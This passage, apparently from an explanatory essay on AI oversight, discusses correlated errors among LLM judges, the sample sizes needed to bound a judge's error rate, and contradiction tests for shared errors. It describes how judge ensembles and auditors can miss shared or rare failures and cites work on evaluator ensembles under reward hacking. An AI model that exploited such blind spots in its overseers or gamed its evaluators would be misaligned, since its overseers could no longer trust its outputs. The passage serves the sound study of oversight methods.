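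*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to rough numerical estimates by 15 models. After subtraction of a model's average error on each question, its repeated answers were essentially uncorrelated, so the remaining variation was sampling noise. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.6–0.7 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. More samples would therefore remove the noise but leave an error that most of the models share.

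Developers can find out where the errors fall by sorting the questions by topic, wording and difficulty, and by whether the AI's own answer was right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions but on none of 530 mathematics problems, a difference that a single figure for all 728 would have hidden.

Measuring a judge's error rate requires a separate sample for each kind of question. If a judge makes no mistakes on 30 questions of one kind, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on that kind is below 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

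### When nobody knows the answers

These measurements may not carry over to the questions that oversight is for. Judges probably do better on questions with known answers, since somebody has already been able to answer them. Training can also change which questions come up, as Irving's debaters might, or how the answers look. AISI points out that auditors who see almost nothing but good work may find it hard to stay alert for a rare failure, and a test with many planted mistakes wouldn't reproduce that difficulty.

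The correlation between judges may also change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, consistent with the trend Goel and colleagues observed. A correlation measured on current judges may therefore underestimate the correlation between future ones.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted, and tested how well it worked on new datasets. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it hadn't seen in training, this fell to 64–66%.

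Contradictions can reveal shared errors even when the correct answers aren't known. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so exactly one of the two was true. If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what the two models agreed on was false, depending on the dataset. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 2–11% was false.

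Ben would fail such a test. He says "it is not untrue that Paris is in France" is false, and he also says, correctly, that "it is untrue that Paris is in France" is false. One of the two must be true, so one of his answers is wrong.

But if Ben believed that Paris was in Germany, he could reject "Paris is in France", accept "Paris is not in France" and pass. A second judge with the same belief would agree with him. As with Li and Cai's supervisors, comparing the judges' answers wouldn't reveal their shared error, though checking a map would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that detecting shared errors requires an outside reference or a further assumption about how judges err.
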